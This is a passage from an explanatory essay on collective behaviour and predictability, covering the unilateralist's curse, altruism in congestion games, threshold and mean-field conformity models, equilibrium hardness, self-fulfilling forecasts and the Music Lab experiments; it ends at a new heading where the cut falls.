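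"The Unilateralist's Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity" gives the example of Thomas Austin, who brought a dozen or two rabbits from England to Australia in 1859 because he thought a few "could do little harm." Many other people could have introduced rabbits and had not. The rabbits multiplied and destroyed large areas of farmland. The curse also applies when any one member of a group can block something good, as each permanent member of the United Nations Security Council can with its veto.

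The 40% figure depends on the scientists making their mistakes independently. If they all relied on the same report, and it had a 5% chance of misleading them, they would all be right or all be wrong. The chance of publication would then be 5%, no matter how many scientists there were.

Bostrom and colleagues proposed a "principle of conformity" for cases where any member of a group could act alone for the common good. Under this principle, members who want to act should become less willing to do so, by just enough to cancel the group's bias toward acting. They could first share their evidence and reasoning, but this may be slow or may itself spread dangerous information, and people often still disagree afterwards.

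Someone who can't consult the others can ask how good the initiative is likely to be if they turn out to be the most optimistic person in the group. Experienced bidders at auctions bid low for a similar reason, since the winner is often the person who most overestimated the prize. In one version of the model, where the true values of initiatives vary as much as people's errors do, two people should each act only if they estimate the value at more than 0.54 standard deviations above zero. With four people, the threshold rises to a full standard deviation. People can follow this rule without talking to one another, but they need to know roughly how many others could act.

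People can also keep their opinions but let the group decide, which the authors describe as "comply in action, defy in thought." If the ten scientists voted and published only with a majority, at least six would have to be wrong for them to publish by mistake, and the chance of that is about three in a million. Even an arbitrary rule, such as deferring to the tallest scientist, would cut the risk from 40% to 5%.

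Perhaps the most serious objection is that people who defied their peers have done a lot of good. Daniel Ellsberg leaked the Pentagon Papers, which revealed how hopeless the American position in Vietnam was, and most of the other people with access to them presumably thought he shouldn't. Bostrom and colleagues answer that we may remember the successes better than the failures, and that a vote including people outside the government might have supported him. They also argue that past societies may have been so deferential that the curse brought them closer to the right amount of independence. That would be no reason to welcome it among today's scientists, who win prizes for being original and first.

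*Is Instinctive Conformism an Actually Rational?* (2017), a blog post, suggests that people may already conform enough to offset the unilateralist's curse, in which case a deliberate policy of conforming would overcorrect. Another post, *Rational unilateralists aren't so cursed*, argues that the curse is not a flaw in collective action that affects every kind of agent, because agents who know how fallible they are can allow for it. Bostrom and his co-authors accept this for ideally rational agents but doubt that humans can usually do the calculation.

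It is also unclear who should have a vote. If only those able to carry out the project can vote, the vote leaves out anyone who thought it harmful and so never acquired the means. The curse follows mathematically from its assumptions, but the advice to conform more is good only for groups that are not already too timid, and there is little evidence on how timid groups are.

### Altruists who get stuck

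The scientists would be fine if they judged correctly. But even altruists who know exactly what their choices will do can end up worse off than selfish people would.

Caragiannis, Kaklamanis and colleagues (2010), in *The Impact of Altruism on the Efficiency of Atomic Congestion Games*, studied this for traffic. In a congestion game, players choose routes or other resources that get slower as more players use them. As Chen and colleagues write the model, each player tries to minimise

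(1 − α) × own cost + α × everyone's total cost.

This is the same α that Ann used, because the total includes a player's own delay, which gets a weight of 1, while everyone else's gets α. Suppose every player is big enough to affect the traffic noticeably, and delays rise in a straight line with the number of users. Caragiannis and his co-authors proved that the price of anarchy, the ratio of total delay in the worst equilibrium to the lowest possible total delay, can then be as high as (5 + 4α)/(2 + α) but no higher. This limit is 2.5 when everyone is selfish (α = 0) and 3 when everyone is fully altruistic (α = 1).

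An example from Chen and colleagues shows how altruism can do this. Here it is with three hauliers, A, B and C, who each send one lorry. Each has a short route of their own, made up of a main road and a side road. Each can also take a long route, which uses both of the other hauliers' main roads and one of their side roads. A main road takes 2 minutes for every lorry on it, and a side road takes 1 minute for every lorry. These are the journey times in minutes:

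| Routes | A | B | C | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All take the long route | 9 | 9 | 9 | 27 |
| A switches to the short route | 8 | 9 | 10 | 27 |
| B switches too | 6 | 5 | 10 | 21 |
| C switches too | 3 | 3 | 3 | 9 |

Suppose they all start on the long routes. If they are selfish, A switches to save a minute. B then switches to save 4 minutes and C to save 7, which leaves everyone on the short routes with the lowest possible total time. But if they are full altruists, A cares as much about the minute C would lose as about the minute A would save, so A has no reason to switch. Neither do B and C, so all three may stay on the long routes and take three times as long as they need to.

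The hauliers' trap is easy to escape, because A would lose nothing by trying the short route, and then B and C would have good reason to follow. Altruists can get stuck much more firmly when they share a cost. Suppose ten tenants split the 1,000 monthly cost of an old boiler, paying 100 each, when a new one costing 50 a month could heat the whole building. A selfish tenant would switch, because she would rather pay 50 alone than 100. The others would soon join her, and each would end up paying 5. An altruistic tenant sees that the old boiler will still cost 1,000 as long as anyone uses it, so switching alone would raise the building's total bill to 1,050. She keeps using the old boiler, and the other nine do too, for the same reason.

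Chen and colleagues proved that the price of anarchy in games like this can reach *n*/(1 − α), where *n* is the number of players. Ten selfish tenants might keep an old boiler that costs up to 10 times as much as the new one. If they cared half as much about each other as about themselves (α = 1/2), they might keep one that costs up to 20 times as much. As α approaches 1, the ratio can grow without limit.

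This happens because an altruist counts the harm that a change would do to other people, so more situations become stable. Some of these additional situations may be very good. For the traffic game, Chen and co-authors also proved that the total travel time in the best equilibrium is at most 2/(1 + α) times the lowest possible. This bound falls from 2 with selfish players to 1 with full altruists. More goodwill can therefore allow a group to settle into both better and worse outcomes than selfish players would.

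Altruism is much more reliable when there are many small players, as in ordinary traffic. With straight-line delays, the highest possible price of anarchy is 4/(3 + 2α − α²), which falls from 4/3 for selfish drivers (α = 0) to 1 for full altruists (α = 1). If moving a stream of cars to another road would reduce the total travel time, moving the first few cars already reduces it a little, so altruists who choose separately can reach the best arrangement. In the Braess example, fully altruistic drivers would split up as the planner wanted. The three lorries are too big for this to work, because the total travel time falls only after the second one has moved.

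Real populations contain both altruists and selfish people. According to Hill and Brown (2024), in *Altruism Improves Congestion in Series-Parallel Nonatomic Congestion Games*, altruists in some networks make congestion worse than if everyone were selfish, even when each driver has a negligible effect on traffic. They worked out when altruists are sure to help in networks built by joining roads end to end or side by side. The Braess network is not one of these, because a road crosses from one route to the other.

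Mixed motives can also make a group harder to predict. Hoefer and Skopalik found in *Altruism in Atomic Congestion Games* that games with some altruistic players often have no stable arrangement, so players may keep switching forever. This does not happen when delays rise linearly with traffic.

It matters a great deal which of these situations people are in, but there is little evidence on how common each one is. Chen and colleagues knew of no systematic real-world study, though they observed that people often do apparently altruistic things, such as acting to protect the environment, with good results.

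### One goal and divided knowledge

The tenants all want the same thing and only need to coordinate, so they could solve their problem by holding a meeting. *Economic Theory of Teams* (Marschak and Radner, 1972) develops a theory of groups like this. *The New Palgrave Dictionary of Economics* (Radner, 2018) defines a team as people with common interests and beliefs who control different decisions and may have different information.

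For example, Cara and Dev want to reopen the roads to their village after a storm. One fallen tree blocks the north road and another blocks the south road, and it takes two people to move either. They each score 10 if they go to the same tree and nothing if they don't. "Both north" and "both south" are both good equilibria. But if Cara and Dev can't talk and each tosses a coin, they will go to different trees half the time. Caring more about each other can't help, because Cara's score already equals Dev's in every outcome.

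Now suppose that clearing one road is worth 10 and clearing the other is worth 6. Neither knows which road is worth more, but each has a private tip with an 80% chance of being right. If both follow their tips, they meet at the tree on the more valuable road 64% of the time and at the other tree 4% of the time, and they miss each other the remaining 32%. Their average score is 6.6. If they had agreed in advance always to go north, they would average 8, which is the best they can do without a phone, even though it means ignoring their tips.

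If Cara can call Dev and tell him her tip, and both follow it, the average rises to 9.2. Dev doesn't need to tell Cara his tip. If it agreed with hers, it would not change their plan, and if it disagreed, the two tips would cancel out and they might as well follow hers. Team theory studies who should know what, and which rules people should follow given what they know.

Members of a team may also withhold useful information for the sake of the goal. *Decision Making and Implementation in Teams* (Blanes i Vidal and Möller) models a team that chooses a project and then works on it. A member who learns that the favourite project is the worse one may say nothing, for fear of discouraging the others. The team can therefore choose the worse project even though every member privately knows that another is better. Some of this silence helps the team by protecting morale, but members conceal more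 than is good for the team.

The best rules for a team quickly become harder to find as its members make more choices. For a single choice, Cara and Dev have four possible rules each: always go north, always go south, follow the tip, or do the opposite. That makes 16 combinations, few enough to check by hand. If they get a new tip and choose again every day, a rule must cover every series of tips that a person might have received so far. Each person then has 16,384 possible rules for three days and more than four billion billion for five.

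In *The Complexity of Decentralized Control of Markov Decision Processes*, Bernstein, Zilberstein and Immerman (2013) proved that even a method that avoids checking every plan can't always be fast. They considered two or more agents that share one goal but each see only part of the situation. A planner decides in advance what each agent should do after everything it might observe. Deciding whether any plan reaches a given score is NEXP-complete, which means it is as hard as any problem in the class NEXP. For problems in this class, a computer can check a proposed solution in exponential time, meaning time that may multiply with each small addition to the problem.

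The proof uses a puzzle about tiling an enormous floor, with rules about which tiles may lie side by side. An examiner puts two agents in separate rooms, tells each one a position on the floor and asks which tile goes there. If the positions are the same, the answers must match. If they are next to each other, the rules must allow the two tiles to lie side by side. A single agent who heard both questions could make up two answers that fit, but agents in separate rooms can be sure of passing only if they have agreed on a correct tiling of the whole floor. Finding a perfect plan for them is therefore as hard as finding out whether such a tiling exists.

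Bernstein and colleagues proved that no computer can solve every problem of this kind in polynomial time, the usual standard for a practical method. They also thought, but did not prove, that the hardest cases would take doubly exponential time, which is how fast the number of Cara and Dev's rules grows. But if a single agent can see everything, a planner can find its best plan in polynomial time.

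The result is about finding the best plan for the hardest problems. It does not show that most teams do badly, or that a good enough plan is hard to find. Goldman and Zilberstein (2011), in *Decentralized Control of Cooperative Systems*, identified easier kinds of problem by features such as whether each agent's situation changes independently of what the others do, and gave fast methods for finding the best plan in two useful classes. But we can't assume that a group will find its best plan just because all its members want to.

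The planner's task is easier if the agents share all their information. *When Is a Game a Markov Decision Process?* (2026) points out that a channel that makes every observation public turns the team's problem into that of a single agent with an incomplete view. The single-agent problem is still hard in the worst case, though probably less hard than the team's. When sending a message carries a penalty, agents must also work out what is worth sending and when. Goldman and Zilberstein found that communication could improve a team's performance but did not make the worst case easier in any class of problem they studied.

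## Can the collective outcome be worked out from the individuals?

Finding the best plan for a group can be practically impossible, but predicting what the group will do without a plan is sometimes easy. Suppose 10,000 people work near a café, and each has a 30% chance of buying a coffee there each day, whatever the others do. The owner can't tell whether a particular person will come in, but she can expect about 3,000 sales a day, and the total will be within about 90 of that on 95 days out of 100.

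The owner is relying on the law of large numbers: the average of many independent choices almost certainly comes close to its expected value. One worker who stays away because of a headache offsets another who comes in because of a craving. The typical error is about 15% of sales with 100 workers but only 1.5% with 10,000. The workers don't need to be alike. If some come almost every day and others hardly ever, the total is even steadier, and the owner still needs to know only their average chance of coming.

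The workers do need to choose independently. Suppose the choices of any two workers have a correlation of 0.01, on a scale where 0 means unrelated and 1 means they always match. This link is too weak to notice, but it raises the typical error from 46 sales to about 460. In percentage terms, the 10,000 workers are then as hard to forecast as 100 independent ones. If the weather causes the link, the owner can check the weather and correct her forecast, but if the workers copy one another, she has to work out where the copying will lead.

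### A crowd of a hundred

Granovetter's *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior* (1978) gives the best-known example. A hundred people are in a square, and each has a threshold, which is the number of others who must be rioting before that person joins in. The thresholds run from 0 to 99, with one person at each number. The person with threshold 0 breaks a window, which brings in the person with threshold 1. Those two bring in the person with threshold 2, and so on until all 100 are rioting.

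If someone whose threshold is 2 replaces the person whose threshold is 1, the first rioter still breaks a window, but nobody is willing to be the second, so the riot ends there. The average threshold has risen only from 49.50 to 49.51. Granovetter remarked that newspapers would report a crowd of radicals in the first case and a lone troublemaker among solid citizens in the second, though the two crowds are almost identical. The same arithmetic applies to harmless choices, such as whether to walk out of a boring lecture.

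A threshold is a simple kind of response function, which gives the probability that an actor makes a choice, given what it sees others doing. Here the probability is 0 below the threshold and 1 at or above it. If F(r) is the share of the crowd whose thresholds are no higher than r, and r(t) is the share rioting at time t, then

r(t + 1) = F[r(t)].

The riot stops growing when F(r) = r. Knowing every threshold therefore makes it possible to predict the riot's size exactly, but a prediction based only on the average threshold may be very wrong.

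Knowing the general spread of thresholds helps, but it is not always enough to predict the outcome. Granovetter also considered thresholds that follow a bell curve with an average of 25. By his rule, about 4 people riot if the standard deviation is 12, and all 100 riot if it is 13, with the jump at about 12.2. He found no obvious sociological explanation for the jump, and he thought such a small change in the spread would seem too trivial for anyone to connect with the effect.

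Real crowds also form partly by chance. Suppose each crowd of 100 is a random sample from a city where every threshold from 0 to 99 is equally common. Granovetter calculated that 37% of crowds would contain nobody with threshold 0, and another 14% would contain exactly one person with threshold 0 but nobody with threshold 1, so more than half would end with one rioter or none. Two cities with the same mix of thresholds could have very different histories of rioting through luck alone.

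*Exact Solution of Granovetter's Threshold Model for a Finite Population* (Fontanari, 2026) derives a formula for the probability of each possible number of participants. If one person is certain to start and the other 99 have thresholds drawn evenly at random, there is a 37% chance that nobody follows, about a 50% chance that at most one person follows, and a 1% chance that everyone follows. The average number of participants is about 12, but this is a poor guide to any particular crowd.

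The odds in this example are an exact prediction of the second of the four kinds. A prediction of the first kind is impossible here without a list of thresholds. The odds also show what a forecast based on averages can miss. A second paper, *Large Deviations and Critical Scaling in the Finite-Population Granovetter Threshold Model* (Fontanari, 2026), confirms the formula and covers populations where the average forecast is that one person's act won't set off a large cascade. A large cascade is still possible if the crowd happens to contain someone ready to join at every step, but the odds of this shrink exponentially as the population grows.

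Who knows whom can matter as much as the thresholds. In another of Granovetter's examples, a man will join a riot once half the crowd has, and 48 of the 100 people are rioting. He would stay out if they were all strangers. But he has 20 friends in the crowd, 15 of them rioting, and he gives each friend twice the weight of a stranger. He sees the equivalent of 63 rioters out of 120, or 52.5%, so he joins. When Granovetter's team simulated friendships like these, the riot of 100 usually shrank to a riot of one, while the riot of one rarely grew beyond five or ten people.

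### Unreliable people and reliable crowds

Macy and Evtushenko (2020) found in *Threshold Models of Collective Behavior II* that crowds can be easier to predict when people do not follow their thresholds exactly. They simulated crowds with thresholds drawn from Granovetter's bell curve at the critical standard deviation of 12.2. When everyone followed their threshold exactly, about a quarter of the crowds reached nearly full participation and the rest stalled.

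They then let people drop out again and make random mistakes about 3% of the time on average, mostly when the number taking part was close to their threshold. All the crowds reached full participation, in about 25 rounds. A missing threshold no longer stops the cascade for good, because eventually someone joins too early and fills the gap.

Whether mistakes make a crowd easier to predict depends on its size and makeup. Crowds of ten remained hard to predict because they had larger gaps between thresholds and fewer people who might bridge a gap by mistake. Mistakes also made some crowds less predictable. If far too few people are willing to start, a forecaster can be confident that nothing will happen as long as everyone follows their threshold. When people make mistakes, a few may start by accident and occasionally bring in the rest.

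### An average that reproduces itself

A forecaster can often describe a large group with a single equation instead of modelling each individual. This method, called mean-field prediction, assumes that everyone responds to the group's average rather than to particular people. Physicists developed it to explain magnets, and *Crises and collective socio-economic phenomena* (Bouchaud, 2012) reviews its use for opinions, markets and new technologies.

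Suppose each member of a group holds opinion A or opinion B. Let m be the number who hold A minus the number who hold B, divided by the size of the group. Then m is 1 if everyone holds A, 0 if the group is evenly split and −1 if everyone holds B. From time to time members look at m and choose again, with the response function

P(A) = ½ {1 + tanh[β(m + h)]}.

The hyperbolic tangent, tanh, is an S-shaped curve that rises from −1 to 1 and passes through 0. The individual leaning, h, is positive if members favour A and negative if they favour B. The strength of conformity, β, sets how sharply members respond to m + h. If β is 0, they choose A or B with equal probability. If β is very large, they almost always choose A when m + h is positive and B when it is negative. Economists have long used the same curve to describe human choices, and De Marzo, Bellina and colleagues fitted it to choices made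 by AI agents in *Conformity Generates Collective Misalignment in AI Agents Societies* (2026).

A member who chooses A adds 1 to the count and a member who chooses B subtracts 1. The average contribution is therefore P(A) − P(B), which equals tanh[β(m + h)]. Members who have all seen the same m choose independently of one another, so in a large group the law of large numbers applies again, and the actual average will be very close to this figure. The group stays where it is only if the average that members produce is the same as the one they responded to:

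m = tanh[β(m + h)].

With β = 2 and h = 0, members conform but have no leaning, and the equation has three solutions: 0, 0.96 and −0.96. The even split (m = 0) is unstable. Suppose 55% hold A, so that m is 0.1. If everyone then chooses again, m becomes tanh(0.2), about 0.2, so 60% hold A. In the following rounds the share rises to 69%, 82%, 93% and 97%, and it settles at 98%. If 45% had held A at the start, the group would have settled at 98% for B.

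With weaker conformity, the even split is stable. If β is 0.5, an m of 0.1 shrinks to 0.05 in one round and 0.025 in the next. Each round multiplies a small m by roughly β, so the dividing line is β = 1. Brock and Durlauf (2001) showed in *Discrete Choice with Social Interactions* that a general class of such models has several self-consistent averages once social influence exceeds a particular strength.

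A leaning changes the collective outcome less than one might expect. This table shows the percentage of members who hold A, with β fixed at 2.

| Leaning h | Chance that a member of an evenly split group chooses A | Stable state against the leaning | Share of A needed to avoid it | Stable state with the leaning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | (no leaning) | 50% | (no leaning) |
| 0.1 | 60% | 3% | 40% | 99% |
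| 0.2 | 69% | 6% | 29% | 99% |
| 0.3 | 77% | none | none | 99% |

When h is 0.1, every member leans toward A, choosing it 60% of the time when they see an evenly split group. But if fewer than 40% hold A at the start, the group moves to a state where 97% hold B.

As the leaning h grows, the state opposed to it weakens and then disappears. De Marzo and colleagues derived the limit from the point where this stable state merges with the unstable solution. There, a small change in m produces an equal change in tanh[β(m + h)], so β(1 − m²) = 1. With β = 2, this gives m = −0.71, and putting that back into the equation gives h = 0.27. A state opposed to the leaning can therefore persist as long as h is between −0.27 and 0.27.

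### Tipping points and history

Suppose nearly everyone holds B, and events slowly make A more attractive. As the leaning h rises from 0 to 0.2, the share holding B falls only from 98% to 94%. Just below h = 0.27, about 85% still hold B, but a slightly larger leaning moves the group to 99% for A. This is a tipping point, a level of a behaviour or pressure at which a small further change moves the whole group to another state. If the group's leaning stays at 0.1, the tipping point is a level of behaviour, 40% of members holding A.

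If A then becomes less attractive, the group keeps it as h falls back past 0.27 and gives it up only when h drops below −0.27. Between those two values, groups with the same members, leaning and strength of conformity can hold opposite opinions because their histories differ. A forecaster who privately surveyed each member's leaning would get the same answers from both groups.

The state in which most members choose against their own leanings is metastable, meaning that it lasts a long time. In a finite group, enough members will eventually choose A, the option they lean towards, by chance to carry the group past its tipping point. But Bouchaud showed that the expected wait grows exponentially with the size of the group. In the example with h = 0.1, and with members choosing one at a time, every ten extra members multiply the wait by about five, and 100 extra members multiply it by about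 seven million. A forecaster who calculated only which state is more likely in the very long run would therefore be wrong about any period that matters to the members.

Near a tipping point, small events can also have effects of very different sizes. If each person who switches causes *n* others to switch on average, and *n* is below 1, a chain started by one person includes 1/(1 − *n*) people on average. That is 2 people when *n* is 0.5, 10 when it is 0.9 and 100 when it is 0.99. Most chains are much shorter than the average and a few are much longer, so a small event can occasionally cause a large swing in opinion.

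These results depend on everyone responding to the same average, which Bouchaud thought realistic when people can see total book sales or an opinion poll. If people respond mainly to their neighbours, a small cluster that switches to the favoured opinion can grow at its edges and take over the group, so the unfavoured state may end much sooner. Bouchaud also found that sudden jumps happen more easily when people have similar preferences, because many are ready to switch at the same moment.

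### Rational consumers and total demand

A mean-field prediction needs a measured response function. Economists once hoped to deduce how a whole market must behave without one, by assuming only that consumers are rational. In the early 1970s Hugo Sonnenschein, Rolf Mantel and Gérard Debreu showed that this assumption implies very little about total demand.

The difficulty is that prices affect people's incomes as well as their choices. Suppose Eve owns 10 bottles of wine and Finn owns 20 loaves of bread. Eve likes one loaf with each bottle, and Finn likes three. If a bottle costs the same as a loaf, Eve can trade half her wine for 5 loaves. She then has 5 bottles and 5 loaves, while Finn has 5 bottles and 15 loaves. All the wine and bread is used, so the market is in equilibrium.

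Now suppose a bottle costs as much as four loaves. Finn cuts back to 2.9 bottles. But Eve's wine is now worth 40 loaves, and a bottle with a loaf costs her 5 loaves, so she wants 8 bottles. Together they want 10.9 bottles, but there are only 10. Total demand for wine has risen even though its price has quadrupled. The shortage would push the price up further, so the market would move away from its equilibrium.

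Eve and Finn are both perfectly rational, but the theorem shows that rationality restricts total demand in only three ways. Total demand must change smoothly with prices. It must stay the same if all prices double, because the value of what people own doubles too. And the total value of what people want to buy must equal the value of what they want to sell. For any pattern of demand that meets these conditions, there is some group of rational consumers, at least as many as there are goods, who would produce it as long as no price gets too close to zero.

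The theorem allows any combination of tastes and possessions, including very unlikely ones, so it does not show that real markets behave so strangely. If everyone had the same tastes and spent each extra pound in the same way, total demand would behave like the demand of a single person. In 1996 the economists Donald Brown and Rosa Matzkin showed that the theory has testable consequences for someone who can observe individual incomes as well as prices. Forecasters therefore need facts about who owns what and can't rely on the assumption of rationality alone.

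### Equilibria that are hard to find

Even complete information about the members may not be enough to predict the collective outcome. John Nash proved in 1950 that every game with a finite number of players and choices has at least one equilibrium, if players can choose at random with fixed odds, as in rock, paper, scissors. But his proof gives no quick way to find one.

In *The Complexity of Computing a Nash Equilibrium* (2009), Constantinos Daskalakis, Paul Goldberg and Christos Papadimitriou proved that finding a Nash equilibrium is as hard as any problem in a class called PPAD. A typical problem in this class is like finding a dead end in a building with one-way corridors, where each room has at most one way in and one way out. You start in a room that has a way out but no way in. If you keep walking, you will eventually reach a dead end, because there are finitely many rooms and you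 can never re-enter one you have visited. But if each room is identified by 100 yes-or-no labels, there may be 2^100 rooms, and nobody knows a shortcut that always works. Xi Chen and Xiaotie Deng showed that finding a Nash equilibrium is just as hard with only two players.

If no quick method can find an equilibrium, the group itself may not find one quickly either, because people adjusting to one another are carrying out a kind of search. A prediction that the group will be in equilibrium could then be wrong for a very long time.

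Many groups face easier problems. Granovetter's crowd always settles within 100 steps, because people only join and never leave. Selfish drivers who switch one at a time to a faster route also eventually stop switching, though this can take a long time. In two-player games where one player's gain is always the other's loss, a computer can find an equilibrium quickly. The hardness result is also about the worst case, and it assumes that no fast method exists for PPAD, which is widely believed but unproven. It is still a reason to ask how a group would reach an equilibrium before predicting that it will.

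### Forecasts that change what they forecast

Merton's list of reasons why plans go astray included predictions that defeat themselves. But Herbert Simon showed in a 1954 paper on bandwagon and underdog effects that a published election forecast can be correct even if voters react to it.

Suppose a private poll finds that 60% plan to vote for a candidate. Some of her supporters will stay at home if she looks too safe, so she loses a quarter of a point for every point above 50% in the published forecast. If the pollster publishes 60%, she gets 57.5% and the forecast is wrong. A published forecast of 58% would be correct, because she would lose 2 points from her original 60%.

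Simon's argument applies whenever people's reaction to a forecast has no sudden jumps. A forecast of 0% can't be too high, and a forecast of 100% can't be too low. As the published forecast rises from 0% to 100%, the result must equal it at some point, so at least one forecast remains correct after everyone has read it.

The argument shows that such a forecast exists, but the pollster can find it only if they know how voters will react. The argument can also fail if a small change in the forecast makes turnout jump. Suppose any forecast above 50% keeps enough supporters at home to leave the candidate with 48%, while any other forecast brings out enough to give her 52%. Then every public forecast is wrong. A large electorate is less likely to behave like this than a small committee, because its members will usually react at different forecast levels.

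There may also be more than one correct forecast. In the mean-field example with β = 2 and h = 0.1, suppose members can't see one another's choices and respond to a published forecast instead. A forecast that 99% will choose A would come true, and so would a forecast of 3%. By choosing which forecast to publish, the forecaster also chooses the outcome. According to Bouchaud, some countries ban opinion polls shortly before elections because polls may affect opinion. The economist Robert Lucas raised the related problem that a policy can change the behaviour economists relied on to predict its effects.

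### Popper on history and Hayek on patterns

Karl Popper argued for a more basic limit in *The Poverty of Historicism* (1957). He said that the growth of knowledge strongly influences the course of history, and that no scientific method can predict what we will come to know. If we could predict the content of a future discovery, we would already have made it. He concluded that nobody can predict the future course of history.

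Popper's argument is strong where an outcome depends on the content of a discovery. Someone in 1900 could not have given the odds of a nuclear war in the year 2000, because nobody had thought of the possibility. But a forecaster can sometimes predict that people will solve a problem, or that a technology will get cheaper, without knowing how. And many outcomes, such as whether a football crowd will stand up this afternoon, don't depend on new knowledge. Popper was attacking large-scale prophecies about where history is heading, and thought that social science could still predict what would happen under stated conditions.

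Hayek claimed that economists can usually predict only patterns, but for a different reason, which is that a forecaster would need too many facts about individuals. Granovetter's crowd supports this claim, since one missing fact among a hundred can change the outcome completely. But Hayek accepted that statistics are enough in some fields, as they are for the café owner, who needs only an average.

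The mean-field equation describes a group that falls between these two cases. The members influence one another strongly, yet three numbers (β, h and the starting value of m) are enough to predict the opinion of a large group, unless it starts close to a tipping point. Fontanari's formula also predicts more than a pattern, because it gives the odds of each outcome. Hayek's claim is therefore too strong as a general rule about groups whose members affect one another, though it may be right about prices in a whole economy, where millions of people trade thousands of goods.

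Whether anyone can collect the facts is partly a practical question. In an experiment, Lazzaro, Mariani and colleagues (*What shifts threshold distributions in social contagions?*, 2025) measured how many others had to adopt a product before each participant would, and found that this threshold varied with the product as well as the person. A forecaster therefore can't measure people's thresholds once and use them for every decision. Collective patterns may carry over better than individual thresholds. Starnini, Baumann and colleagues (*Opinion dynamics*, 2026) point to regularities that recur across societies, such as the way votes are distributed in elections.

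### Which predictions each limit rules out

None of these limits rules out all prediction. What each one excludes depends on what the forecaster knows and is trying to predict.

| Limit | What it rules out | What remains possible |
|---|---|---|
| One member can change the result | The exact outcome, unless the forecaster knows every threshold | The odds of each outcome, average effects over many groups, and patterns |
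| Several equilibria | The exact outcome, if the forecaster knows only the members' leanings and conformity | A list of possible outcomes, and often the actual one if the forecaster also knows the starting point |
| Sonnenschein, Mantel and Debreu's theorem | All but the most general patterns, if the forecaster knows only that consumers are rational | All four kinds, given enough data on what people own and want |
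| Hardness of finding an equilibrium | A quick method that predicts the exact equilibrium of every game | Exact predictions for easier games, and patterns |
| Forecasts that change the outcome | An exact public forecast that ignores its own effect | A correct public forecast, if the forecaster knows how people will react and the reaction has no jumps |
| Growth of knowledge | The exact outcome and its odds, where they depend on the content of future discoveries | All four kinds where new knowledge matters little, and some long-term patterns |

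The effect of a change is hardest to predict near a tipping point. In the group with β = 2 and h = 0.2, 94% hold B. Raising the leaning by 0.05 reduces that share to 90%, but raising it by 0.1 reduces it to 1%. A reformer who tried only the smaller increase might conclude that persuasion hardly works.

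## How well have human societies been predicted?

Eight publishers rejected the first Harry Potter book. They may have been bad judges, or the book may have needed unforeseeable luck. It is hard to tell which, because history happens only once. In *Web-Based Experiments for the Study of Collective Social Dynamics in Cultural Markets*, Salganik and Watts (2009) imagined rewinding the world to the day the book came out and rerunning it several times. The book's qualities would explain its success if it became a hit every time, but chance must have played a part if it became a hit only sometimes.

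### Eight histories of the same songs

Nobody can do this for Harry Potter, but it is possible in a small artificial market. For *Experimental Study of Inequality and Unpredictability in an Artificial Cultural Market* (2006), Salganik, Dodds and Watts built Music Lab, a website that offered 48 songs by unknown bands. Over five months it drew 14,341 visitors, mostly young Americans, who could listen to, rate and download as many songs as they liked.

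The researchers ran two experiments. In each, the website randomly assigned visitors to one of nine separate "worlds". In one of these, the independent world, about 1,400 people saw only the names of the bands and songs. In each of the other eight, about 700 people also saw how often earlier visitors to their own world had downloaded each song. Every world started with the same songs and no downloads.

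In the first experiment, each visitor to an influence world saw the songs in a random order. They had about a 20% chance of listening to the song that was currently most popular, and a 7% chance of listening to a song of average popularity. In the second experiment, the website listed the songs with the most downloaded at the top, and those chances became almost 50% and about 5%.

The researchers measured unpredictability by comparing each song's market share (its share of all downloads) between worlds. If a song gets 2% of downloads in one world, 5% in another and 11% in a third, the gaps between pairs of worlds are 3, 6 and 9 points, and the song's unpredictability is their average, 6 points. The experiment's eight worlds make 28 pairs, and the market's unpredictability is the average over all 48 songs. A score of zero would mean that each song's market share was the same in every world.

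Some differences would appear even without social influence, because different people visited each world. To estimate their size, the researchers split the independent world at random into two halves of about 700 people, compared the halves in the same way, and repeated this 1,000 times. In both experiments, the influence worlds differed from one another significantly more than the halves did. Unpredictability was about 50% higher in the second experiment than in the first, though this increase just missed the usual 0.05 threshold for statistical significance (p ≈ 0.06).

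Salganik and colleagues concluded that knowing more about the songs or the visitors could not remove this unpredictability. That may be slightly too strong, because the visitors in each world were similar but not identical. Someone who knew every visitor's tastes and order of arrival, information no record company has, might have made better predictions, just as someone who knew every threshold could predict Granovetter's riot.

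A song's appeal still mattered. The researchers measured it by the song's market share in the independent world, where nobody could copy anyone. The most appealing songs rarely did badly and the least appealing rarely did well, but almost any other result was possible. The most appealing songs varied the most in market share, so failure was easier to predict than success.

Salganik and Watts later worked out how much this information would help an executive who had to predict every song's market share. With no information, the executive could only guess that each song would get an equal share. They also ran a third experiment, with 2,930 visitors who were older and more international, and asked whether one group's results would help predict the other's. The table shows how much each kind of information reduces the error of the equal-shares guess.

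| What the executive knows | Predicting a world in the second experiment | Predicting a world in the third experiment |
|---|---|---|
| Each song's appeal to the same group of people | 16% | 38% |
| Each song's success in an influence world of the other group | 2% | −3% |

Even perfect market research would have left most of the prediction error. A song's success with the other group did not help predict its success, because it reflected chance in one world as well as different tastes. Salganik and Watts called these comparisons purely suggestive. They suspected the third experiment was more predictable because its visitors listened to twice as many songs, so they were less likely to miss good ones.

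These are exact predictions, and two other kinds looked much easier in Music Lab. Sorting the songs by popularity increased inequality so much that every influence world in the second experiment was more unequal than every one in the first. But it hardly changed which songs did well on average across the eight worlds, where the correlation between the two experiments was 0.93. Changing the visitors changed the ranking of the songs considerably but left inequality much the same. A forecaster could therefore have predicted how concentrated a new market would be without knowing which songs would lead it.

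Eight histories are too few to give reliable odds for each song. More recent experiments have many more histories. *Popularity Feedback Constrains Innovation in Cultural Markets* (2026), for example, used 128 separate markets in which 1,008 people edited small black-and-white images and passed them on.

### When the charts are false

Salganik and Watts also tested the effect of false popularity figures. In *Leading the Herd Astray* (2008), they inverted the true popularity ranking in a market with 12,207 participants, so that unpopular songs looked like hits. For most songs, the false popularity became real over time, much as a published forecast can cause the outcome it predicts.

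But the very best songs recovered in the long run, so the false ranking did not hold for the market as a whole. The false ranking still weakened the link between a song's appeal and its popularity, and it led people to download fewer songs overall.

*Self Correcting Dynamics in Social Influence Processes* explains how a better option can recover. Many people choose whatever is most popular, but a substantial number choose what they think is best instead. Their choices make the better option a little more popular, which gives later people more reason to choose it, and it may eventually take the lead. The students who trusted their own evidence and broke information cascades had a similar effect.

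In a later reanalysis of Music Lab, Van de Rijt found that popularity matched appeal more closely as listeners made more choices. Salganik and Watts had thought that running the experiment for longer would change little, because their measure of unpredictability had levelled off. Both may be right, since a change in recent choices takes a long time to show up in a running total. A forecast that the best song will win may therefore be poor after a few hundred listeners but much better after a million, if the market lasts that long.

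### How far a post will spread

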